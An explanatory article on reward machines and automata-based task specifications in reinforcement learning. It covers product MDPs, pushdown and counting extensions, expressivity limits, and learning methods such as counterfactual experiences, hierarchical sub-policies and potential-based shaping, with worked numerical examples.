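# Reward machines and automata-based task specifications for learning agents

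## Tasks whose success depends on the history of a run

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. The standard reward depends only on the agent's latest step, but success in many ordinary tasks depends on what happened earlier in the run. Explicit task specifications address this limitation by stating, in a form a machine can check, which runs count as success. One kind is the reward machine, a small finite-state device that follows the events of a run and gives reward according to the stage the task has reached. Another is a formula in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what happens always, eventually or until something else happens.

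### Rewards, policies and Q-learning

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. It is named for the Markov assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The standard model also requires the reward to be Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the latest transition (the state the agent left, the action it took and the state it entered).

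A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The discounted return of a run, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, adds up its rewards and gives later ones less weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth step counts for 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so maximising the discounted return favours finishing sooner. An optimal policy has the highest expected discounted return from every state.

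The agent does not know the transition probabilities and has to learn from experience. Q-learning, the classic method for small problems, keeps a table with one number q(s, a) for every state and action. The number estimates the discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

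The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state s′. The bracketed term is the difference between the estimate from the latest step and the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference the agent adds to the old estimate. In an example with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and every table entry starting at 0, entering a goal cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. The first arrival raises the entry for the last step from 0 to 0.5. On the next run, the step before it earns no reward but leads to a cell whose best entry is 0.5, so its entry rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Value spreads backwards from the reward in this way, one step per run at first. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to the optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

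Because the update takes a maximum, it uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes that action. Q-learning can therefore learn the value of the best policy from experience that a different policy produced, such as one that explores by picking a random action a tenth of the time. Researchers call this off-policy learning.

### An errand in an office

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) use a small grid-world office as the running example in *Reward Machines*. The agent moves one cell at a time north, south, east or west. It picks up coffee when it enters a cell with a coffee machine, delivers the coffee when it enters the office cell, and breaks a decoration when it steps on one. The task is to bring coffee to the office without stepping on a decoration.

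If the state records only the agent's position, a Markovian reward assigns one value to the move from the doorstep into the office, regardless of what the agent did earlier. Three different runs could end with this move. In the first, the agent collects coffee on the way and steps on no decorations. In the second, it walks straight to the office with nothing to deliver. In the third, it collects the coffee but then steps on a decoration. The first run deserves a reward, say 1, and the other two deserve 0, so any single value is wrong for at least one of the three.

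Giving small separate rewards for reaching the coffee cell and the office cell doesn't solve this, because the agent can step on and off the coffee cell and collect its reward repeatedly. The agent also needs some memory to carry out the errand, however it is rewarded. If the coffee machine is at the end of a dead-end corridor, the agent has to walk in and out through the same cells, but a policy that depends only on position gives the same action probabilities on both journeys. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes a related case, a robot that should make coffee only on request. A learner whose state leaves out the request may settle on making coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask for it and how much it costs to make.

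Whether a reward is Markovian thus depends on what the designer puts into the state. The office errand has a Markovian reward if the state adds two yes-or-no facts to the agent's position: whether the agent is carrying coffee and whether a decoration is broken. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, some such addition exists in all but pathological cases. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove observed in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) that finding a good one takes considerable cleverness, especially if the enlarged set of states is to stay small. Storing the entire history would always work, but the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. Ten steps with four possible moves at each already allow over a million sequences of moves.

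*Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) argues that history-dependent tasks are more common than Markovian ones, since people tend to describe a task as a sequence of milestones. This argument is based on how people talk about tasks, not on a count of them, but it fits the examples in this literature, most of which are errands, patrols and recipes.

### Propositions, traces and automata

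Describing which parts of the history matter requires a vocabulary coarser than grid positions. A proposition is a named yes-or-no fact about a moment of the run. The errand needs three: *coffee* (the agent is at a coffee machine), *office* (it is at the office) and *decoration* (it is on a decoration). A labelling function is the program or model that determines which propositions are true at each step. In the grid world, it looks up the cell the agent has just entered and returns a set containing that cell's mark, or the empty set if the cell has no mark. The trace of a run is the sequence of sets the function returns. Two runs through different corridors have the same trace if the agent meets the same marks at the same steps.

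A finite automaton reads such a trace one set at a time. It has a finite number of states, one of them initial, and a rule that gives the next state for every combination of current state and incoming set. Some of the states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a trace if it is in one of them when the trace ends. Four states are enough for the errand. The automaton starts in *no coffee* and moves to *has coffee* when the proposition *coffee* comes true. From *has coffee* it moves to *delivered*, the accepting state, when *office* comes true, and the run ends. From either of the first two states it moves to *broken* when *decoration* comes true, and it never leaves *broken*. Any other input leaves the state unchanged.

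The three runs from above, shortened to their last few steps, look like this:

| Run | Trace | States of the automaton | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean delivery | {coffee}, {}, {office} | no coffee → has coffee → has coffee → delivered | yes |
| Arrival without coffee | {}, {}, {office} | no coffee → no coffee → no coffee → no coffee | no |
| Delivery after a breakage | {coffee}, {decoration}, {}, {office} | no coffee → has coffee → broken → broken → broken | no |

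All three end with the same move, but the automaton is in a different state just before that move in each. That state contains all the history needed for the errand. On a grid of 100 cells, an agent that tracks its position and the automaton's state has at most 400 combinations to learn about, however long its runs are. A reward machine is roughly an automaton of this kind with rewards attached to its moves.

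### What must come about and what must never happen

The errand combines an achievement condition, that the agent reaches the coffee and afterwards the office, with a safety condition, that it never steps on a decoration along the way. An agent that never moves satisfies only the safety condition, while one that delivers the coffee but steps on three decorations satisfies only the achievement condition. Alechina and Logan's *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching slides on reward machines, separates the two conditions in its formula for a version of the errand that includes the mail. One clause forbids stepping on decorations at any point and another lists the things to fetch and deliver, so a reader can check or change either clause without touching the other.

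Combining task completion and damage in a single reward loses information. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' version, a clean delivery gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0. A total of 0 may mean that the agent never found the coffee, or that it found the coffee and then broke a decoration. Anyone who sees only the totals, including the learner, cannot tell these failures apart. Alechina and Logan separate them by assigning a reward of minus infinity to a violation. This works when the agent can avoid the decorations with certainty. If every route carries some small chance of a slip, every policy that attempts the errand has an expected return of minus infinity, and the reward no longer ranks a careful policy above a reckless one.

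*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which a finite penalty, the obvious compromise, fails. An agent must reach a goal without touching a bad state, and it has two actions. The first always leads through a bad state and then to the goal. The second leads to the goal without touching a bad state with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent enters a bad state and stays there forever. The first action never meets the specification, and the second meets it with probability 1 − p, so the second is better for every p below 1.

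Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1, each step in a bad state gives a penalty of r, and γ = 0.8. The first action is worth 0.8 − r. The second is worth 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr, where p is the slip probability, because a penalty of r on every step for ever adds up to r / (1 − 0.8) = 5r. At p = 0.1, the second action is better if r exceeds 0.16. That threshold rises to 0.48 at p = 0.15 and 3.04 at p = 0.19. When p is 0.2 or more, no penalty makes the second action better, because the expected penalty for getting stuck is at least as large as the penalty for one certain violation. In the case Littman and colleagues present, p is 0.3, so a heavier penalty increases the first action's advantage over the second, which has a 70 per cent chance of success.

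Littman and colleagues admit that the example is a bit contrived, though they report the same effect in large, natural problems. The example also assumes the same penalty for every bad state. A designer who knew the map could get the right behaviour by penalizing one bad state more than the other, but that reward would encode the map and need rewriting for the next building. Giving the agent memory is better, because safety conditions, like sequences of errands, depend on the history of a run. If the agent records whether it has ever touched a bad state, the designer can give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal without having touched one and 0 otherwise. The first action is then worth 0 and the second 0.8(1 − p), so the second correctly ranks higher for every p below 1.

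Writing the two conditions separately does not guarantee that they are the right ones. The office specification forbids breaking decorations, for example, but does not mention spilling coffee on the carpet. Toro Icarte and colleagues concede that a designer may forget to penalise some unwanted change and that reward machines do not solve this problem in general.

### From rewarded behaviours to reward machines

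The idea of rewarding a stretch of behaviour predates its use in learning. In 1996, Bacchus and colleagues proposed making reward a function of the whole history of states so far. Since there are infinitely many histories, the designer cannot list a reward for each one. Instead, the designer gives a finite list of temporal-logic formulas, each with a value, and at every step the agent receives the sum of the values of the formulas that are true of its history. The formulas refer only to the history so far, on the principle that an agent should be rewarded for what has actually happened.

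A reward formula must specify some details that the phrase "reach the goal" leaves open. A formula that is true whenever the agent is at the goal gives reward at every such step, which encourages the agent to stay there, whereas one that is true only at the first arrival gives reward once. For a coffee robot, another formula rewards only the first delivery after a request, so the robot gets no reward for coffee that nobody ordered.

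The main result of Bacchus and colleagues was an algorithm that enlarges the state automatically. It labels each original state with a formula that summarises the relevant past and produces an ordinary MDP whose optimal policies are also optimal for the original problem. For a reward that falls due when Q holds and P held two steps earlier, with P and Q the only propositions, the four original states become twelve. The growth can be much larger. If a reward depends on whether P held n steps ago, the agent must remember n yes-or-no answers, so any algorithm needs 2ⁿ different labels. Their work was on planning, where the transition probabilities are known in advance.

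Around 2016 and 2017, several groups adopted temporal logic in reinforcement learning to specify tasks for agents that lack such knowledge. A common method was to translate the formula into an automaton, reward the agent when the automaton reached an accepting state, and learn over pairs of environment and automaton states. Littman and colleagues compared specifying tasks to programming, with the environment as the input, the reward function as the program and the policy as the output. Ideally, the same program would work on every input.

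Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced the name "reward machine" in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, which focused on the reward function itself rather than the specification language. They observed that somebody always has to program the reward function, even for a robot in the physical world, but that the agent normally has access only to the program's output. They saw little reason to hide the program's structure from the agent. An agent given the machine for the coffee errand can use the task's division into two stages, first the coffee and then the office, to learn faster.

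## What a reward machine is and what it can express

### The formal definition

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine relative to a set of propositions P, a set of environment states S and a set of actions A. It has five parts, ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states.
- u₀ is the initial state, a member of U.
- F is a finite set of terminal states outside U. The run ends when the machine enters one of them, and a task with an empty F never ends.
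- δᵤ is the transition function. It gives the next machine state for every state in U and every set of true propositions.
- δᵣ is the reward function, which determines the machine's output.

In a full reward machine, δᵣ assigns an ordinary reward function r(s, a, s′) to each machine state, and the agent receives that function's value for its latest transition. In a simple reward machine, δᵣ takes the machine state and the set of true propositions and returns a number. A full machine can therefore penalize the agent for the fuel it burns on each move even if no proposition describes fuel use, while a simple machine can vary the reward within a machine state only when the set of true propositions differs. Every simple machine has an equivalent full machine. If L is the labelling function, the full machine assigns to state u the reward function that maps (s, a, s′) to the simple machine's output,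 δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)).

Definitions vary slightly between papers. For instance, *RM-VLM* (2026) assigns rewards to pairs of old and new machine states and makes accepting and rejecting end states optional.

### The coffee machine, step by step

The coffee errand needs a simple machine with two non-terminal states and one terminal state, "end". Three propositions can be true in eight combinations, so δᵤ has sixteen cases to cover, and six rules cover them all:

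| Machine state | True propositions | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee) | neither *coffee* nor *decoration* | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | *coffee* but not *decoration* | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | *decoration* | end | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | neither *office* nor *decoration* | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | *office* but not *decoration* | end | 1 |
| u₁ | *decoration* | end | 0 |

On the earlier clean delivery, {coffee}, {}, {office}, the machine moves to u₁, stays there and then ends the run, giving rewards of 0, 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted return is 0.9² = 0.81.

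If the agent steps on a decoration after collecting the coffee, the trace is {coffee}, {decoration}. The machine moves from u₀ to u₁ and then to a terminal state, and both rewards are 0. The run ends before the agent can reach the office.

An agent that visits the office before getting coffee might produce the sequence {office}, {}, {coffee}, {}, {office}. No rule for u₀ mentions *office*, so the machine stays in u₀ for the first two steps. It moves to u₁ at the third step, stays there at the fourth and ends the run with reward 1 at the fifth. The return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the early visit lowers the return only by delaying the reward. A designer who considers the early visit a failure has to add a rule that ends the run when *office* is true in u₀.

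One terminal state is enough here because the reward depends on the propositions. Under the definition in *RM-VLM*, the reward depends only on the machine states before and after a transition, so a delivery and a breakage from u₁ need separate end states to have different rewards.

### The product MDP

The reward is still non-Markovian for an agent that observes only its position. The product MDP fixes this by adding the machine state to the environment state. Its states are pairs ⟨s, u⟩, and it keeps the actions and the discount factor of the environment. Its transition probabilities, as long as the run has not ended, are:

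p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

All the randomness comes from the environment. Once the environment has moved from s to s′, the labelling function and δᵤ determine u′. The reward for the transition is δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′), or δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)) for a simple machine. The reward depends only on u, s, a and s′, which all belong to the latest transition of the product, so it is Markovian.

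The move from the doorstep into the office, which no single reward value could fit, is now two transitions: from ⟨doorstep, u₀⟩ it leads to ⟨office, u₀⟩ and gives a reward of 0, while from ⟨doorstep, u₁⟩ it ends the run and gives a reward of 1. On a grid of 100 cells with four actions, the Q-learning table grows from 400 entries to 800. Any algorithm that finds optimal policies for MDPs also finds them for the product, even if it ignores the machine's structure.

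The agent must be able to observe u for this to work. An earlier framework, RMLGym, computed rewards with a monitor whose state the agent could not observe, so the same action in the same environment state could earn different rewards for no reason visible to the agent. In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) gave the agent the monitor's state and found that it learned history-dependent tasks more effectively. They also introduced intermediate rewards, so access to the monitor's state may not account for all the improvement.

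### Failure as an ending and failure as a penalty

In the reward machine for the coffee task, a breakage ends the run without a reward, so the agent loses only what it could still have earned. This does little to deter the agent from risking a breakage when the alternative is slow. Suppose a shortcut to the office takes 5 steps but causes a breakage on the fifth with probability p, while a safe detour takes 10 steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the shortcut is worth 0.9⁴(1 − p) and the detour 0.9⁹, so the shortcut is better whenever p is below about 0.41. A penalty of r for the breakage lowers that threshold to about 0.41 / (1 + r). With a penalty of 9, the agent still prefers the shortcut if the risk is below about 4 per cent.

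If every step carries a penalty, an agent can prefer to end a run without reward, because ending it stops the penalties. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a chain of four states in which each move gives a reward of −1. From the start, one action leads directly to an unsafe state, where the run ends, and the other leads to the goal in two moves. When actions always have their intended effect, failing gives a total reward of −1 and succeeding gives −2, so the optimal policy is to fail. The goal becomes the better choice only when the penalty for the unsafe state exceeds 2.

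Nangue Tasse and colleagues' general formula sets the critical reward for an unsafe ending to (R_min − R_max) × D / C, or to R_min if that is lower. R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest possible rewards, and D is the largest expected number of steps to the end of a run under any policy that is certain to finish. C is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of a safe ending. For the chain, the formula gives (−1 − 0) × 2 / 1 = −2. They prove that, in undiscounted tasks, any reward below the critical value makes every optimal policy minimise the probability of an unsafe ending.

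Computing D and C requires knowledge of the environment that a learner doesn't have, so the algorithm estimates them from the values the agent has learned. Choosing a huge penalty to be safe can slow learning, as the larger penalties did in tests of penalties from 0 to 5 on a grid with a lava cell, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats the discounted case. It models failure as a state that the agent never leaves, with a reward of −K at every step. If an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps, the agent receives at most R_max per step before the penalties start, whereas staying safe yields at least R_min per step forever. Safe actions are therefore better if K exceeds (R_max − R_min) / γᴴ − R_max, where γ is the discount factor. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and H = 10,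 that threshold is about 1.87 per step. This assumes that the agent can always avoid failure from a safe state, which is false if every route carries some risk of failure.

Applying the penalty once, at the end of the run, also resolves the two-action example of Littman and colleagues. If both violations end the run with the same penalty, the action with the lower risk of a violation is always better.

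### Regular expressions and the parcel test

A full machine with one state can express any Markovian reward, since it can output that reward function at every step. With more states, it can reward the same transition differently after different histories, if a finite set of regular expressions can distinguish those histories. A regular expression is a pattern built from single symbols by sequence, choice and repetition, such as "any number of steps without a decoration, then coffee, then any number of steps without a decoration, then the office". Finite automata accept exactly the sets of traces that such patterns describe, so reward machines can handle sequences, loops, conditions and prohibitions, but they can't count without an upper limit.

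No reward machine can reward exactly the runs in which an agent collects any number of parcels at a depot, closes its van and then delivers as many as it collected. A machine with n states cannot have a separate state for each of the n + 1 counts from 0 to n, so at least two counts, say 3 and 7, must lead to the same state. From then on, the machine gives the same rewards for the same deliveries. If it rewards three deliveries after three collections, it also wrongly rewards three deliveries after seven.

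This argument assumes that the environment state does not show how many parcels are in the van. If it does show this, the latest transition reveals when the last parcel leaves, and a small machine is enough. A finite machine also works if there is a maximum number of parcels, N. It needs one state for each number collected, from 0 to N, and one for each number still to deliver, from 1 to N. That makes 2N + 1 states, or 101 for fifty parcels.

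Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023), in *Counting Reward Automata*, encountered this growth in the number of states in an office task. The agent collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee for each person with mail and delivers everything. A reward machine for this task needs a separate state for every combination of stage and counts, and the researchers needed complex algorithms to generate their machines. They consider such machines hard to write and to check for errors, which weakens one of the main arguments for an explicit specification.

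Reward machines have other limits. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) notes that a standard machine cannot represent a noisy reward because its output is a fixed number, and proposes a stochastic version. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), reward machines also cannot express conditions on infinite sequences, such as visiting a charging station infinitely often. A machine without terminal states can reward each visit, but no finite number of visits determines whether the agent meets the condition. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) adds an acceptance rule for infinite runs.

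### Adding a stack or counters

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to the machine, a store of symbols in which only the top one is accessible. Each move depends on the machine state, the input and the top symbol, and can remove that symbol or put new ones on top. For the parcel task, the machine adds a token for each collection, changes state when the van closes and removes a token for each delivery. It gives the reward when only the marker at the bottom of the stack is left. Two non-terminal states are enough for any number of parcels.

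A stack also preserves order. In one task, the agent has to find a treasure in a maze and return by retracing its path. The machine adds each direction to the stack on the way in. On the way out, it accepts only the opposite of the direction on top and then removes that direction. Pushdown reward machines can express every task that corresponds to a deterministic context-free language, a class that includes all regular languages as well as nested and mirrored sequences.

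The drawback is that the product MDP has many more states, because each state now includes the contents of the stack. After up to 20 moves in four directions, there are about 1.5 trillion possible stacks, compared with 21 if there is only one kind of token. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also define policies that depend only on the top k symbols of the stack. For k = 1 and four directions, there are only five cases, including the empty stack, however long the path is.

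A policy that sees only the top k stack symbols can match the best policy with full access if product states that differ only below those symbols have the same value and the same optimal actions. In the maze, the top symbol is enough to determine the next step back. It is not enough when the stack holds one to five paint stains and the agent must request the right amount of soap for all of them at once. In the experiment, only the agent with access to all five symbols always chose correctly.

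Bester and colleagues use counters instead. Each move of a counting reward automaton depends on the machine state, the input and whether each counter is at zero. The move can raise or lower each counter by a fixed whole number. For the trace {collect}, {collect}, {close}, {deliver}, {deliver}, a single counter goes through the values 1, 2, 2, 1 and 0, and the machine then gives the reward. An automaton that never changes its counters is an ordinary reward machine. The office task with mail and coffee takes three non-terminal states and two counters, whatever the amount of mail.

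An automaton with one counter is less powerful than one with a stack, but two counters are enough to simulate any computer program. As a result, no general procedure can decide whether a two-counter automaton will ever reach a rewarding state when its runs have no length limit, whereas such procedures exist for finite and pushdown automata.

Bester and colleagues argue that the added expressive power does not make the automaton more complex. This is true of the number of states a designer writes down, but the agent still has to learn about every combination of counter values. If runs last at most 100 steps and each counter rises by at most 1 per step, two counters can multiply the number of product states by 10,000. Varricchione and colleagues prove that for some tasks, such as recognising mirrored sequences, this factor grows exponentially with run length for any counting automaton.

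The experiments reflect this difference. On a plain counting task, a pushdown agent with access to the top symbol of the stack and a counting agent with a more efficient learning method both succeeded. In the treasure task, the top-symbol agent learned to solve mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells, while the pushdown agent with full access to the stack and a counting agent with ordinary Q-learning solved only the smallest. The comparison disadvantages the counting agents, because their automaton had to encode the path as one enormous number by repeated small additions, and a time limit cut episodes short. In a delivery task, pushdown agents that used a hierarchical learning method and trained with four deliveries per run completed eight in tests, whereas a finite machine built for at most four deliveries would have no states for the other four.

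Other extensions store values. The machines of Donnelly and colleagues can require an agent to move south exactly as far as it has moved north, whatever the distance, so they may have infinitely many states. Richer notation does not always let reward machines express more tasks, however. Varricchione and colleagues note that existing hierarchies of reward machines, in which one machine can call another but never itself, still cannot express all context-free tasks.

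### Tasks that no Markovian reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study the limits of Markovian rewards, which have no memory. They describe a task in a finite environment as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of runs of a fixed length. In the strict version, a reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if every policy in the set is optimal from the start state and every other policy is worse. They prove that each of the three kinds of task includes some that no Markovian reward can express.

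For some tasks, a Markovian reward cannot make every acceptable policy optimal without also making unacceptable ones optimal. One example is a task in which an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A smaller example shows why. An agent visits two states, each with the same two actions, and must choose a different action in each. Two policies are acceptable, and between them they use both actions in both states. If a Markovian reward makes both policies optimal, both actions are optimal in each state. Any combination of optimal actions is also an optimal policy, so the two policies that repeat the same action are optimal too, even though they violate the task.

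A reward machine can express the grid task if the propositions identify the agent's moves. It needs a starting state and one state for each of the four directions. The first move determines which direction state the machine enters. After that, each move in the same direction earns 1 and any other move ends the run. The task allows an optimal agent to choose its first direction at random, but the agent must then keep moving in that direction. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that Abel and colleagues resolved a counterexample in later work by constructing a richer state, as the product MDP does.

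Memory does not help with another of their examples, in which an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. The two policies produce the same runs, and therefore the same traces, so no reward machine can distinguish them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* excludes by assumption any preference between policies with identical results. This limitation matters little to a designer who cares only about what the agent actually does.

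Abel and colleagues also tested how common inexpressible tasks are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all cases, some of the sets had no suitable Markovian reward, and the proportion without one rose as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. Random sets of policies are not much like the tasks people give agents, so these proportions are weak evidence of how often tasks are inexpressible in practice.

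For a known environment, an algorithm can find a suitable Markovian reward in polynomial time or report that none exists. Knowing the environment matters because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markovian reward to express an ordering of policies.

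Some tasks cannot be expressed even by a reward that depends on the whole history, because they concern the distribution of outcomes over many runs. Suppose an agent should deliver coffee in exactly half of its runs. It could toss a coin at the start of each run and follow either a policy that always delivers or one that never does. Its expected return is the average of the expected returns of those two policies, so under any reward machine at least one of them does at least as well as the coin toss.

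## Learning algorithms that use the machine's structure

An agent can treat the product MDP like any other MDP and learn from its rewards alone. But if the designer also gives the agent the machine, it can work out the reward and the next machine state for any transition, even in stages of the task it hasn't reached yet. Toro Icarte and colleagues compare plain Q-learning with three methods that use this information: replaying each step in every machine state, learning a separate sub-policy for each move of the machine, and adding rewards for progress.

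### Q-learning on the product MDP

The baseline is ordinary Q-learning with the machine state added to the table, which then has an entry q(s, u, a) for every environment state s, machine state u and action a. After each step, the agent applies the labelling function to the transition and looks up the next machine state u′ and the reward r. It then updates q(s, u, a) towards r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′), or towards r alone if the run has ended.

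This method keeps Q-learning's guarantee of an optimal policy in the limit, but it is slow because the agent learns about each machine state separately. An agent that enters the office before it has coffee learns only that this move earns nothing in u₀. When it later picks up its first coffee, the machine moves to u₁, where the Q-values still have their starting values, and the agent has to find the office by trial and error again.

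### Counterfactual experiences

Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) changes only the correction at the end of each step. After each real transition from s to s′, the agent supposes in turn that the machine had been in each non-terminal state ū. It uses the transition function to find the next machine state, δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′)), and the reward function to find the reward. It then corrects q(s, ū, a) as if it had had that experience.

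Take an agent that walks from the doorstep into the office without coffee. With α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and every entry starting at 0, the single move produces two corrections:

| Machine state | Next machine state | Reward | Entry for the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee, the real state) | u₀ | 0 | stays at 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee, counterfactual) | end | 1 | rises from 0 to 0.5 |

If the agent later steps from the corridor onto the doorstep, still without coffee, the u₁ entry for that step rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. By the time the agent finds a coffee machine, the u₁ entries may already contain a route to the office. The agent never chose these actions while holding coffee, so CRM needs an off-policy method such as Q-learning.

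The replayed experiences are valid because the machine state does not affect the environment's transitions. A step from the doorstep into the office has the same probability in u₀ and u₁, so one observation is a fair sample for both. Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof therefore applies directly, and tabular CRM converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

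The argument fails if the dynamics depend on the machine state. If a robot moves more slowly when it carries coffee, and the environment state doesn't record the load, then steps without coffee are misleading evidence about steps with it. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) covers such environments and restricts the sharing to automaton states with the same transition probabilities. While the agent is still inferring which states those are, a wrong guess can corrupt many entries at once, and the algorithm omits counterfactual updates by default.

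CRM reworks Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), the method in the 2018 paper that introduced reward machines. QRM keeps a separate table for each machine state and updates all the tables after every step. With tables, the two methods make identical updates. When the environment has too many states for a table, a neural network has to estimate the values. QRM then needs one network for each machine state, whereas CRM uses a single network that takes the machine state as part of its input. Methods that use neural networks this way usually store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, so adding CRM only requires adding the counterfactual transitions to the buffer.

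### One sub-policy for each edge

In hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), the agent learns a sub-policy for each of the machine's edges, which are its possible moves from one state to another. It also learns a higher-level policy that chooses among the edges leaving the current machine state. The chosen sub-policy controls the agent until the machine state changes or the run ends. If the state changes and the run continues, the higher-level policy chooses again.

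The sub-policy for the edge from u to v learns from the machine's own reward, plus a bonus when the machine moves from u to v and an optional penalty when it moves to any other state. In the tabular experiments, the bonus was 1 and the penalty was 0. As in CRM, the agent updates every sub-policy after every step, so it can learn to reach the office while it is looking for coffee. After a sub-policy runs for k steps, the agent updates the higher-level policy using the sum of the discounted rewards from those steps plus γᵏ times the value of the best next edge.

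In the office task that requires both coffee and mail, the higher-level policy can choose which item the agent fetches first, and it can learn to start with whichever is closer. Toro Icarte and colleagues leave out edges that keep the machine in the same state or lead to a breakage, since no good policy in their environments would choose them.

HRM can settle on a worse policy than CRM because each sub-policy is trained to finish its own stage as soon as possible, regardless of what comes next. Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the start and 12 steps from the office, and another is 5 steps from the start and 4 from the office. The coffee sub-policy learns to go to the first, so the errand takes 15 steps, with a discounted return of 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23. Going to the second would take 9 steps, with a return of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The higher-level policy can't correct this, because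 the only useful edge from u₀ is "get coffee", and that sub-policy always goes to the machine nearer the start.

*Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026) gives the corresponding guarantee for agents that maximise their average reward over time. Learning converges to the best policy that chooses between the given sub-policies. Whether this is also the best policy overall depends on the sub-policies, and a better higher-level algorithm cannot make up for poor ones.

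Committing to a sub-policy can cause further losses. If an agent sets out for the mail and a random slip leaves it next to the coffee machine, HRM still makes it fetch the mail first. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the loss caused by being unable to interrupt a subtask from the loss caused by learning under that restriction. In their experiments on hierarchical learning in general, addressing both losses brought complementary gains.

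### Extra rewards for progress

In the coffee errand, the agent gets no reward until its first successful delivery. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way, but careless additions can change the task, as when an agent steps on and off the coffee cell to collect a reward repeatedly. Potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, avoids this problem. The designer gives each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds this bonus to the reward for every transition:

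γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate the potentials from the machine alone. They treat the machine as a small planning problem in which the agent can make any proposition true at will, and compute the best discounted return from each machine state. From u₁, the agent could deliver at once, so the value is 1. From u₀, it would first need one step to get coffee, so the value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The potentials are the negatives of these values, −0.9 for u₀ and −1 for u₁, while terminal states have potential 0. With γ = 0.9, the bonuses are:

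| Move of the machine | Task reward | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| stays in u₀ | 0 | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 |
| u₀ to u₁ (coffee) | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0 |
| stays in u₁ | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 |
| u₁ to end (delivery) | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| u₀ to end (breakage) | 0 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |
| u₁ to end (breakage) | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Waiting earns slightly more after the coffee than before it, which gives the agent a reason to collect coffee. The bonuses don't change the optimal policy, even though the table also seems to encourage idling and breaking decorations, because the discounted bonuses of every run from the start add up to exactly 0.9. An agent that breaks a decoration on its first step gets 0.9 at once. One that waits forever gets 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. If the agent collects coffee on the third step and delivers it on the sixth, its discounted bonuses are 0.09, 0.081, 0, 0.0729, 0.06561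 and 0.59049, which also sum to 0.9.

The totals match because the intermediate potentials cancel. The bonus at step t, counting from 0, contributes γᵗ⁺¹Φ(uₜ₊₁), and the next bonus subtracts the same amount. This leaves −Φ(u₀) = 0.9 and a final term. If the run ends, the final term is 0 because the last state has potential 0. If the run goes on forever, discounting shrinks the term to 0. A run with a delivery on the sixth step is therefore worth 0.59 + 0.9 = 1.49, and any run without a delivery is worth 0.9.

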